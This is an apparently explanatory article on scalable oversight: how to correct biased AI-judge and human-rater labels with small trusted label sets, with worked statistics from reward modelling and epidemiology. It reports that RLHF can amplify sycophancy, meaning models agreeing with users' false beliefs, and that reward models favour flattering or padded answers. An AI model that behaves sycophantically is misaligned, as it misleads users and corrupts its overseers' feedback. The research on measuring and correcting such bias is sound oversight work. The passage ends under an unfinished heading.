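# Using small sets of trusted labels to correct biased feedback in AI oversight and reward modelling

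## Biased feedback and what a trusted subsample adds

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on how to judge AI systems' work when it is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check item by item. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual framing, in which a weak but well-intentioned judge, such as a person or a trusted model, evaluates the output of a more powerful system, and developers use these evaluations as feedback to improve that system.

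Most of the judgements in use today are cheap labels from hurried human raters or from AI judges, which are language models that grade or compare the outputs of AI models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five language models of 2026, whose verdicts cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per thousand. An expert verdict can take an hour. Many of the mistakes in cheap labels err in the same direction, which makes them more harmful than random mistakes would be. Epidemiologists and econometricians have long had the same problem with questionnaires, quick medical tests and survey answers. They measure a small subsample accurately, use it to learn how the cheap measurement errs, and correct the large dataset accordingly.

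### From preferences to a trained policy

Human feedback on language models usually takes the form of comparisons. A rater reads two responses to a prompt and records the better one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the reason: a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1, but can often tell which of two is more accurate. Developers then fit a reward model to the comparisons, that is, a model that gives any response a numerical score. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

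P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If a short, correct answer A has a reward of 2 and a long, less accurate answer B has a reward of 1, the gap of 1 means A should win 73% of comparisons. A gap of 0 would give 50%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. The training algorithm works backwards from the recorded choices, adjusting the rewards until the predicted choices match them as closely as possible. Only the difference between rewards matters, so rewards of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. The comparisons also determine the rewards only for the kinds of response that raters saw.

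Developers then use the reward model in place of the raters to train the policy, which is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Training pushes the policy towards high rewards, while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. This procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses its ideal outcome, in which the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability times e^(β × reward), where β measures how hard the training pushes. Training can therefore turn a moderate preference among raters into a near-certainty in the model. If the starting policy produces A and B equally often and A's reward is 1 higher, the trained policy produces A 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3.

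### Random noise and systematic bias

Suppose the raters are distracted and flip 20% of their verdicts at random, whichever answer is better. A's share of wins falls from 73% to 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 27%, or 64%. The reward gap the model learns shrinks from 1 to 0.57, but A stays ahead, as it would at any flip rate below one half. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise at 5 to 20%. More labels help here because they narrow the uncertainty around 64% until A's lead is clear. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the scaling trend seen with clean labels persisted, with a slightly looser fit, even when random noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 preference labels.

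Suppose instead that the raters make no random errors but favour longer answers, perhaps because, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, a longer response looks more helpful. They rate B 1.3 points too high, which puts it 0.3 points ahead of A, so A wins only 43% of comparisons. With 100 labels, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 33% to 52%. This range includes 50%, so a careful developer would still hesitate to say which answer is better. With 10,000 labels, the interval runs from 42% to 44%, and the developer confidently concludes that the worse answer is better. A policy trained on the resulting rewards with β = 3 produces B 71% of the time.

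What separates the two cases is whether the errors cancel. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, put the condition in Bradley–Terry terms. Influences on raters that are independent of one another and centred on a stable preference act like noise. A persistent shift in one direction survives averaging, even if every rater works alone. (The shift that concerns them, from stress during annotation, is a hypothesis they have yet to test.)

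Shapira and colleagues prove a result of this kind for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They show that even with unlimited labels, which remove all noise, the reward favours agreement wherever raters favour it on average. To see how common this bias is, they took questions in which the user voices a mistaken belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. All the prompts were built to tempt a model into agreement, so the percentages don't show how common the bias is in everyday use. When the researchers sampled several responses and kept the one with the highest score, larger samples increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others. The bias predicted both changes, which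 is good evidence for the mechanism.

### How human and AI judges err

Biases towards length and flattery are easy to anticipate, but other errors come from how people check answers. Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from the constructed language Lojban. Participants stated their confidence, read an answer from GPT-4, spent about twenty minutes researching online, and stated their confidence again. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time. Half of them also received guidelines that GPT-4 had written for checking its answer.

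The guidelines did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Since the model was right on 75% of the questions, a participant who accepted every answer without reading it would have done about as well. Researching a question made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Many took the absence of contrary evidence as confirmation. Adding more such evaluators would not fix this, because they tend towards the same wrong answers. The participants were laypeople working on hard questions with an old model, and experts might well do better.

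In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. The researchers planted the mistakes themselves, and could tell which ones people missed because experts had already established the correct answers. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes that required an understanding of the reporting rules. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. The bias is systematic because the chance of a miss depends on the kind of item, even though no participant preferred wrong answers.

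AI judges are also biased. Lukassen and colleagues showed judges pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, changed a feature that should not matter, and counted how many verdicts changed. They also sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the changes that repetition alone produced, which removes most of the noise. The table gives the remaining changes per 100 verdicts.

| Change to the pair | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o (2024) | Five judges of 2026 |
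|---|---|---|---|
| The answers swap places | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| One answer takes on an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
| The better answer gains an invented citation | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
| The better answer gains padding | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| The worse answer gains padding | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |

Position bias, the best-known fault of AI judges, has nearly disappeared from these tests. It may persist on longer material. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2's verdicts were inconsistent on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset when the two outputs were swapped. Position bias is also the easiest bias to remove, since a developer can run the judge on both orders and average the results.

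Tone and length are harder, because some of the preference for them may be deserved. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed judges the same content in plain prose and with markdown formatting. On a subsample of 30 pairs, four of five judges, all models from 2024 and 2025, chose the formatted version 73 to 97% of the time. Two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average, so correcting the judges' rate down to 50% would overshoot.

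Another reason a standard discount for length would fail is that length bias differs between judges, so a correction learned from one can be in the wrong direction for another. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded responses, whereas the 2026 judges penalise them. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) finds that GPT-4o-mini favours longer responses 11.3 points more than humans do, and Qwen2.5-7B 1.9 points less.

Reward models share these weaknesses. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took only pairs that a judge had first ranked correctly and measured how often a misleading cue then reversed the verdict. The rate ranged from 11.4% to 26.6% across seven reward models. Two of them were equally accurate on unaltered pairs, at about 83%, but the cues reversed one model's verdicts twice as often as the other's, so high accuracy does not rule out bias.

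A panel of judges doesn't offer much protection either. In the tests of emotional tone by Lukassen and colleagues, some rewritten answers changed the verdicts of almost every language-model judge, while others changed almost none. Either the judges share a bias, or the rewrites that changed most verdicts made the answers worse and deserved lower ones. Lukassen and colleagues concede that only human judgements of the same items could show which explanation is right.

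### What a trusted set must satisfy

Without trusted labels, it can be unclear how often a model behaves in a certain way. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), two AI judges graded the same responses for sycophancy. One found it in 6.67% of them and the other in 35.30%. Nobody independently checked the responses on which the judges disagreed, so either figure could be the more accurate one.

A trusted set is a small sample of items that have both the judge's label and a trusted label, which researchers treat as the truth, such as an expert verdict or a verified outcome. Researchers can compare the two labels to work out how often the judge passes good items and fails bad ones (its sensitivity and specificity). Alternatively, they can subtract the judge's label from the trusted label for each item, average the differences, and add the result to the judge's overall average (residual correction).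 Most of the data still has only the judge's labels.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) includes a small trusted set of 48 responses, which four annotators labelled without seeing an AI judge's grades for them. When the judge disagreed with the annotators' majority, it almost always marked as incorrect a response that they considered correct. The judge's grades therefore probably understate how often the tested models were right. How far the trusted labels could be used to correct those grades depends on three conditions.

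**The trusted labels must be true.** The annotators agreed with one another at 0.63, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and the judge agreed with their majority at 0.70. Some of the judge's apparent errors may therefore be the annotators' errors, which a correction would carry into the result.

**The items must resemble the target population**, meaning all the items about which one wants a true answer, or on which a model will be trained or used. These 48 came from the graded responses, eight from each of six experimental groups, but a length limit cut off ten of them. The annotators barely agreed on those ten (0.14), and most of the analysis excludes them, so it doesn't show how the judge treats truncated responses.

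**There must be enough trusted labels.** After excluding the truncated responses and three tied votes, 35 items remained. An error rate of 20% measured on 35 items has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. A sample this size is large enough to show a lopsided pattern but too small for a precise correction.

Drawing the trusted set at random from the target population meets the resemblance condition by design, apart from chance variation. Developers may instead borrow a set from an older benchmark, another model's outputs or a field where answers are easy to verify, but its mix of mistakes may differ from the target population's. Participants in a study by Beck and colleagues missed 18% of misspelt numbers and 69% of mistakes about the rules. If four in five mistakes in a borrowed set are misspelt numbers and the rest concern the rules, checkers with these miss rates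 will appear to miss 28% of mistakes. If the target population has the opposite mix, they will miss 59% there. This gap can arise even if every trusted label in the borrowed set is correct, and more labels of the same kind would only make the 28% estimate more precise.

Applying this method to AI feedback raises three questions. The first is how many trusted labels a correction needs, when each may take an expert an hour. The second is what happens when those labels do not represent the work being judged, because they come from elsewhere or because training has since changed the policy's responses. The third is whether a correction that is valid for estimating a quantity, such as the share of correct answers, also works for training a model. For an estimate, it is enough that the errors cancel on average, but training moves a policy towards the highest-scoring responses, including any that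 the correction has left overrated.

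## Estimating a true rate from a faulty test or an AI judge

The simplest thing to estimate from cheap labels is a rate, such as the share of people who have a disease or the share of a model's answers that are good. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, because a screening test misses some ill people and flags some healthy ones, and these errors cancel only by chance. The paper also gave epidemiologists a way to correct the estimate using the test's sensitivity and specificity.

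### Deriving the correction

An AI judge that passes or fails answers is a test of the same kind. Let θ be the true share of good answers, which the developer wants to know, and p the share that the judge passes. Write q1 for the judge's sensitivity and q0 for its specificity. Good answers make up a share θ of the total, and the judge passes q1 of them. Bad answers make up the other 1 − θ, and the judge wrongly passes 1 − q0 of those. Adding the two groups gives

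p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, a short review of the method, solve this for θ. Gathering the terms in θ gives p = (1 − q0) + θ(q0 + q1 − 1), and therefore

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J, the judge's pass rate on good answers minus its pass rate on bad ones. It is named after W. J. Youden for a 1950 paper, although Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, also credits an 1884 paper by C. S. Peirce. If a judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, J is 0.60, and each extra percentage point of good answers raises the overall pass rate by only 0.6 points. Dividing by J corrects for this. When J is 0, the judge passes good and bad answers equally often, so its pass rate carries no information about θ and the formula has no solution.

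Suppose this judge passes 7,200 of 10,000 answers, or 72%. Experts label a random sample of 200 further answers from the same source and find 140 good and 60 bad. The judge passed 126 of the good ones, a sensitivity of 0.90, and failed 42 of the bad ones, a specificity of 0.70. The corrected rate is

θ = (0.72 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70

Counting forwards confirms this result. If 7,000 of the 10,000 answers are good, the judge passes 6,300 of them and 900 of the 3,000 bad ones, for a total of 7,200. The raw rate is only 2 points too high because the 700 good answers that the judge wrongly fails offset most of the 900 bad ones that it wrongly passes. These errors offset each other less when the model is weaker. If only 40% of the answers were good, the same judge would pass 54%, which is 14 points too high.

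The formula sometimes returns impossible rates. *Potential for Bias in Prevalence Estimates*, a 2025 review of COVID-19 antibody studies, gives an example from Swiss schoolchildren, whose test had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 99.2%. In June 2022, 94.5% of them tested positive, slightly more than the 94% expected if every child had antibodies. The formula therefore puts the true share at 100.5%. Rounding down to 100% does little harm here, but a similar failure near zero can be serious. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that screened the work of transaction agents and flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. With no flags, the corrected defect rate is zero or negative whatever the judge's specificity, so the formula cannot recover the defects the judge missed.

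### How precise the corrected rate is

The pass rate, the sensitivity and the specificity are all estimates, and an error in any of them moves the result. A small error in p moves θ by 1/J times as much. An error in q0 matters only for the bad answers, so its multiplier is (1 − θ)/J, and by the same logic the multiplier for q1 is −θ/J. When the errors are independent, squaring the multipliers and adding up the variances gives

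Var(θ) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / J²

Here n is the number of answers with only the judge's label, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of bad and good answers in the trusted set. Edwards and colleagues attribute this formula to Rogan and Gladen's original paper. A weak judge makes the estimate much less precise because the formula divides by J². This multiplies the variance by 1.2 when J is 0.9, by 2.8 when J is 0.6, and by 100 when J is 0.1.

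In the worked example, the three terms in the brackets are 0.00002, 0.000315 and 0.000315. Dividing their sum by 0.36 gives a variance of 0.0018 and a 95% margin of error of 8.3 points either way. Only 3% of the variance comes from the cheap labels, so running the judge on a million more answers would barely help. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, the margin would fall to 1.5 points.

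The developer could also have ignored the judge and estimated the rate from the 200 trusted labels alone, which gives 70% good answers with a margin of 6.4 points. The corrected estimate has a margin of 8.3 points, the same as 116 trusted labels would give without the judge, so the correction wasted 84 of the 200 labels.

The waste arises because the formula does not use the judge's pass rate within the trusted set. Suppose the judge had passed 24 of the 60 bad answers instead of 18. Its measured specificity would fall to 0.60, and the formula would give (0.72 + 0.60 − 1)/0.50, or 64%, although the trusted set still contains 70% good answers. The judge's pass rate would be 75% in the trusted set and 72% on the other 10,000 answers. Because the trusted set is a random sample, that gap must be due to chance. As an identity in Fiedler implies, the formula is equivalent to subtracting the trusted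 set's pass rate from the pass rate on the other answers, dividing the difference by J, and adding the result to the share of good answers in the trusted set. Here, the 3-point chance gap lowers the estimate by 6 points.

Residual correction adds the gap without dividing it, which gives an estimate of 67%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the variance of this estimate is always smaller than Rogan–Gladen's in large samples when the trusted set is chosen at random. In the original example, its margin of error is 5.6 points, and other estimators can be more precise.

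The kind of trusted label matters as well as the number. Edwards and colleagues correct the results of a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) in an East African study. In a separate validation study, the test had been positive for 208 of 221 infected people and negative for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no infections. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the 32 uninfected people in the validation study. Nearly everyone in the main study was uninfected, so the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which was estimated from one false alarm among those 32 people.

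### When the trusted set has a different mix

The formula suits cases where the share of good answers differs between the trusted set and the target population, but the judge's error rates on good and bad answers are the same in both. This can happen when a developer collects extra bad answers to study the judge's mistakes, or reuses a trusted set from before the model improved. Suppose the experts in the worked example had labelled 100 good and 100 bad answers. The judge would pass 90 of the good answers and 30 of the bad ones. The table compares the estimates each method would give for the same 10,000 answers, 70% of which are good.

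| Method | Random trusted set (140 good, 60 bad) | Balanced trusted set (100 good, 100 bad) |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone | 70% | 50% |
| Residual correction | 70% | 62% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 70% | 70% |

With the balanced set, the first method only recovers the mix of good and bad answers that the developer chose. Residual correction also fails, because the average gap between the trusted labels and the judge's labels depends on that mix. Rogan–Gladen measures the judge's accuracy separately on good and bad answers, so its estimate doesn't depend on the chosen mix.

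*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) applied the method to AI judges largely for this reason. Its simulation held the true share of good answers at 50% and varied their share in the trusted set from 25% to 75%. Of the five estimators compared, only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased throughout.

The simulation assumes that the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is good. Real judges' verdicts also depend on length, tone and the type of mistake. Suppose the bad answers in the target population are subtler than those in the trusted set, and the judge catches 60% of them instead of 70%. It then passes 75% of all answers. The formula, still using 0.70, estimates that 75% of answers are good when the true rate is 70%, and the margin of error doesn't account for this bias.

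Medical testing has the same weakness. If the people used to validate an antibody test were severely ill, their infections may be easier to detect than mild ones. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) warns that this mismatch can overstate a test's sensitivity and lead researchers to underestimate how many people have antibodies. As one remedy, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting the estimate for each group, and combining the results. This requires enough trusted labels in every group, and works only for features that the developer recorded. Reusing error rates from one AI model to evaluate another also assumes that the rates are the same for both.

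*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction on a large scale. GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers as similar or not. Its estimated sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968, based on 164 labelled pairs. At that specificity it would call 3.2% of pairs similar even if none were, so the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the raw rate fell below 3.2%. They explicitly assume that the error rates are constant across all the pairs. The trusted set is too small to test this assumption closely, since it contains only three false positives among 94 dissimilar pairs.

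### When the raw rate is closer to the truth

Correcting a rate for bias can make it less accurate overall, because the correction adds random error. Greiner (2003), in *A decision criterion for the application of the Rogan-Gladen estimator*, compared the corrected and raw rates by their mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, which includes both bias and random error. According to Fiedler, Greiner showed by approximation and simulation that the corrected rate can have the larger mean squared error.

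In the worked example, the raw rate of 72% is typically off by about 2 points, nearly all of it bias, while the corrected rate has a standard error of 4.2 points. With this judge and 200 random trusted labels, the raw rate is more accurate than the corrected rate whenever the true share is between about 64% and 85%. Outside that range, the corrected rate's advantage grows quickly. At a true share of 40%, the raw rate is off by 14 points and the corrected rate typically by about 5.

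A developer doesn't know in advance which case applies. The raw rate's margin of error is also misleading. The interval calculated from the 10,000 verdicts runs from 71.1% to 72.9%, which excludes the true 70%. The corrected interval is wide, but it reflects the actual uncertainty. The raw rate may therefore be the better single guess, but it is a poor basis for a claim about uncertainty.

When a test is very accurate, correcting its raw estimate often makes little difference. *Potential for Bias in Prevalence Estimates* found that 76% of 314 antibody studies made no correction. For the 122 uncorrected studies that reported both error rates, the reviewers expected 60% of the raw estimates to be within 1 percentage point of the truth, though the worst was off by 12. The median test in the review had a sensitivity of 95.1% and a specificity of 99.6%, which few AI judges come close to on difficult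 material.

### Intervals and label budgets for AI judges

Lee and colleagues object to the common practice of reporting a judge's raw pass rate with no correction or interval. Their interval uses the variance formula above, with an adjustment that Lang and Reiczigel published for disease testing in 2014. Before calculating the judge's sensitivity and specificity, they add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to each group of trusted labels. Without these additions, a judge that made no mistakes on 20 bad answers would get an estimated specificity of exactly 1, with no uncertainty. They also add about two passes and two fails to the cheap labels, and shift the centre of the interval slightly. In the worked example, the adjusted interval runs from 61.4% to 78.4%.

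They tested the interval in simulations with the same sensitivity and specificity as the worked example, using 1,000 labels from the judge and 200 trusted ones. Across 21 true rates from 0 to 100%, with 10,000 repetitions of each, their 95% interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. The interval around the raw rate almost never did, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors cancelled out.

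They also give a rule for dividing a fixed budget of trusted labels between bad and good answers:

m0/m1 = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q0)/(1 − q1)]

The first factor assigns more labels to whichever kind of answer seems more common, and the second assigns more to the kind on which the judge errs more often. The developer first estimates the error rates from a pilot of about 10 answers of each kind. In the worked example, the rule gives 80 bad and 120 good answers, and the margin shrinks only from 8.3 to 8.2 points. The gain is larger when one kind of answer is much more common than the other. If only 10% of the answers were good, an even split would give a margin of 13.6 points, and the rule's split of 151 bad and 49 good would reduce it to 11.2.

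The saving depends on choosing answers by their true quality, which nobody knows until an expert has labelled them. If one in ten answers is good, finding 49 good ones would take about 490 expert verdicts. The rule therefore suits developers who already have a labelled pool, or who can produce bad answers by planting mistakes.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better response. They treated the votes as the truth and estimated the win rates of six older models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a random 10% of the votes as the trusted set. Over 100 random splits, the correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95 to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

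Lee and colleagues also prove that the correction reduces bias once the trusted set exceeds a modest size. For a judge that is right 80% of the time on both good and bad answers, the formula gives a threshold of about five labels. This is compatible with Greiner's result because bias is only the average error over many repetitions. Any single rate corrected with five trusted labels could still be far from the true rate.

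Using the trusted labels alone is a harder baseline to beat. Lee and colleagues show that, if the judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers and judge labels are unlimited, the corrected estimate can have the smaller variance only when J is at least 0.71, an accuracy of about 85%. At that accuracy, the true rate must also be near 50%. At 90% accuracy, it can be anywhere between 17% and 83%.

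None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of model responses, GPT-4.1-mini met it. Newer judges may do better, but people disagree about which response they prefer, which limits how well any judge can match their votes. The comparison also assumes that the trusted labels are a random sample of the target population. The balanced set in the table above is not a random sample, so an estimate from its trusted labels alone would be wrong however precise it was.

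The method extends to grades with more than two levels, but it needs more trusted labels. The developer replaces sensitivity and specificity with a table showing how often the judge gives each grade to items of each true grade. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers with six possible grades and a judge that favoured the middle ones. In the simulation, 250 papers deserved a "weak accept". The raw count averaged 312 and the corrected count 265. The standard error rose from 2.4 to 11.8 papers, because the same 200 trusted labels now had to be used to estimate 30 error rates.

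### Certifying that a failure rate is below a limit

Sometimes a developer needs a decision more than an estimate, such as whether a model fails rarely enough to release. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the same correction into a pass-or-fail test. The test starts by assuming that the model's failure rate is at or above the limit, and certifies the model only if the data make this implausible. The aim is to certify an unacceptable model at most, say, 5% of the time.

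The developer first converts the limit on bad answers into a limit on flagged answers. The judge in the worked example flags 70% of bad answers and 10% of good ones. If the limit is 40% bad answers, a model exactly at the limit would have 0.70 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60, or 34%, of its answers flagged. The developer then subtracts a safety margin for the uncertainty in both the flag rate and the judge's error rates. Here the margin is 4.7 points, so the model passes if the judge flags fewer than 29.3% of its answers. The judge flagged 28%, so the developer can certify the model.

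With a limit of 35%, the cut-off falls to 26.6% and the model no longer qualifies. Treating the judge's measured error rates as exact would have set the cut-off at 30.2% and certified the model, but the 200 trusted labels are too few to support that conclusion.

The guarantee is approximate because the theorem bounds the risk of a false certificate at the chosen 5% plus a term of unstated size, which shrinks as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may be poor when the trusted set is very small or failures are rare. This is a serious limitation for safety work, where the most worrying failures are often rare. If 1% of answers are bad, a random trusted set of 200 will contain about two bad answers, far too few to measure how often the judge catches them.

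A valid test can still have little chance of certifying a model that deserves it. Feng and colleagues derive a condition under which their test is more likely than a test on the trusted labels alone to certify such a model. J² must exceed a threshold that depends on the limit, the true failure rate and the judge's errors. In the worked example with a limit of 40%, J² is 0.36 and the threshold is 0.75, so the developer would do better to use the trusted labels alone.

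Their experiments covered classifiers of toxic comments and hate speech, and the safety of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. All the procedures they compared kept false certificates to about 5%. When the judge was accurate, the judge-based test clearly outperformed the trusted labels alone, but tests based on residual correction usually did better than both, especially with poor judges. Feng and colleagues accept this loss of power in exchange for explicit error rates, which a developer can use to see how a judge fails and to choose between judges. Choosing a judge requires a separate set of trusted labels. If a developer tries several judges on one trusted set and then uses the best of them to certify the model on the same set, they will tend to pick a judge that did well there by chance, which raises the risk of a false certificate above 5%.

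## Diet and disease in the Nurses' Health Study

Researchers often want to estimate a relationship, such as whether women who eat more fat are more likely to develop breast cancer. Errors in cheap labels affect a relationship differently from a rate, and need a different correction. A classic example comes from the Nurses' Health Study, a large study of American nurses. In 1980, according to *Dietary fat and the risk of breast cancer* (1987), 89,538 nurses with no history of cancer completed a questionnaire about their diet, and 601 of them developed breast cancer over the next four years. After adjustment for calories and known risk factors, the fifth of women who reported eating the most fat had 0.82 times the risk of the fifth who reported eating the least (95% interval 0.64 to 1.05). Researchers had suspected that fat raised the risk. The study found no evidence of this, but a poor questionnaire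 could have hidden a real effect.

The questionnaire asked how often each woman ate 61 common foods, and its answers are the easily collected labels. The trusted labels come from 173 participants who weighed and recorded what they ate for four separate weeks over about a year. *Reproducibility and validity of a semiquantitative food frequency questionnaire* (1985) compared the two measures. After adjustment for calories, their correlation ranged from 0.36 for vitamin A from food alone to 0.75 for vitamin C including supplements.

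Data from the 173 women alone could not have answered the cancer question, because at the cohort's rate only about one of them would have developed the disease in four years. Trusted labels alone were hard to beat for estimating an AI model's pass rate, but for this question they are useless without the cheap labels.

### Regression calibration

Rosner, Willett and Spiegelman published the standard correction in 1989. It starts from a model that links a woman's risk to her true intake, X:

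log odds of disease = α + βX

The researchers want β, but for most women they have only the questionnaire's figure, Z. They therefore take three steps.

1. In the full cohort, they fit the model with Z in place of X, which gives a naive coefficient.
2. In the trusted set, they regress the diet records on the questionnaire. This gives a line, expected X = a + λZ, whose slope λ is the average difference in true intake for each unit of difference in reported intake.
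3. They divide the naive coefficient by λ.

The division works because replacing X with a + λZ in the first equation turns βX into βa + βλZ, so the naive coefficient estimates βλ. The substitution is approximate for this kind of disease model, but it performed well in simulations by Rosner and colleagues for true odds ratios up to 3.

*Regression Calibration Demo*, a teaching exercise that uses the nurses' data, gives the figures needed to calculate a slope. For total fat, the standard deviation is 16.3 g a day in the records and 22.0 g in the questionnaire, and the two measures have a correlation of 0.37. The slope is 0.37 × 16.3/22.0, or 0.274. If one woman reports eating 10 g more fat than another, she actually eats about 2.7 g more on average, so the naive coefficient for 10 g of fat reflects the effect of only about 2.7 g. For alcohol, the correlation is 0.85 and the slope is 0.67, so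 the naive coefficient needs much less correction.

The women also reported eating less fat than they recorded, 56 g a day against 69 g. Residual correction would add 13 g to the cohort's average, correcting the estimate of how much fat nurses eat. It would not help with the cancer question, because adding 13 g to every woman's intake leaves the differences between women unchanged. A correction that is valid for one quantity can therefore be useless for another calculated from the same data.

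### What the correction changed

The nurses misreported their intake of fat, calories and alcohol, and women who reported more fat also reported more calories. When several related measures contain errors, the uncorrected coefficient for any one of them can be too large or too small. *Correction of logistic regression relative risk estimates and confidence intervals* (1990) extends the method to this case by regressing the accurate measures on all the questionnaire measures together. The table shows its results for breast cancer, with 95% intervals in brackets.

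| Increase in daily intake | Relative risk before correction | Relative risk after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol, 25 g | 1.33 (1.14 to 1.55) | 1.62 (1.23 to 2.12) |
| Saturated fat, 10 g | 0.94 (0.83 to 1.06) | 0.84 (0.59 to 1.20) |

The correction nearly doubles the estimated excess risk from alcohol, from 33% to 62%. The saturated fat estimate moves further below 1, and its interval becomes much wider. For a single measure, the variance of the corrected coefficient shows why:

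Var(β) ≈ [ Var(naive coefficient) + β² Var(λ) ] / λ²

Dividing by a slope below 1 magnifies both the naive coefficient and its random error. The second term adds the uncertainty in the slope, which the researchers estimated from only 173 women. In the alcohol result, the correction multiplied the logarithm of the relative risk by about 1.7. Stretching the original interval by the same factor on the log scale gives roughly 1.25 to 2.10, and the published interval is only slightly wider, so more diet records would have narrowed it very little. In the AI judge example, by contrast, nearly all the uncertainty came from the trusted set. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* (Keogh and White, 2014) notes that the error in the slope is often small enough to ignore. However, the second term grows with β, so researchers need a larger trusted set when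 the effect is strong.

The correction also adds no evidence that an effect exists. With a single measure, dividing by λ changes the estimate and its original standard error by the same factor, and the uncertainty in λ can only weaken the result. The correction does give a better estimate of how large the effect is, or could be. The 1990 paper argues that questionnaire errors cannot explain the failure to find a substantial harm from saturated fat, because even the corrected interval extends only to 1.20.

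The slope and the conclusion depend on a straight-line relationship between reported and true intake. In the teaching exercise, a test clearly rejects a straight line for alcohol. Allowing a curve changes the corrected odds ratio from 1.24 to 1.27 for 12 g of alcohol and from 0.93 to 0.96 for 10 g of total fat. Both changes are small compared with the width of the intervals.

### Error that depends on the disease

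Regression calibration also requires the questionnaire's errors to be unrelated to the disease once true diet is known. If two women eat the same amount of fat, the one who reports eating more must be no more likely to develop cancer. Keogh and White call this assumption crucial. The nurses' study is partly protected against this problem because the women answered before they were diagnosed with cancer, so a diagnosis could not have influenced their answers.

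Suppose the researchers had instead questioned women after diagnosis, and that fat has no effect on breast cancer. Some patients, looking for a cause, might overstate how much fat they used to eat. If this raises the patients' average reported intake by 5 g, and reported intakes in both groups follow a bell curve with the questionnaire's standard deviation of 22 g, the uncorrected odds ratio for 10 g of fat is 1.11. Dividing the coefficient by 0.274 raises it to 1.46. If patients instead understate their intake by 5 g on average, perhaps out of embarrassment, the uncorrected odds ratio is 0.90 and the corrected one is 0.69. The correction increases the error in both cases, because the true odds ratio is 1.

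This kind of error can also hide a real effect. If each extra 10 g of fat raised the odds of cancer by 20%, patients would have eaten about 4.8 g more than other women, but the questionnaire would show a difference of only 2.4 g. If patients also understated their intake by 2.4 g, this difference would disappear. The naive coefficient would then be zero, and dividing it by a slope would not recover the effect.

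Errors in reported diet can predict disease even when women are asked before diagnosis. If body weight affects the risk of cancer and heavier women underreport what they eat, for example, the reporting error will predict cancer. Researchers can adjust for body weight, which they measure, but not for influences they did not record.

### When the diet records are wrong too

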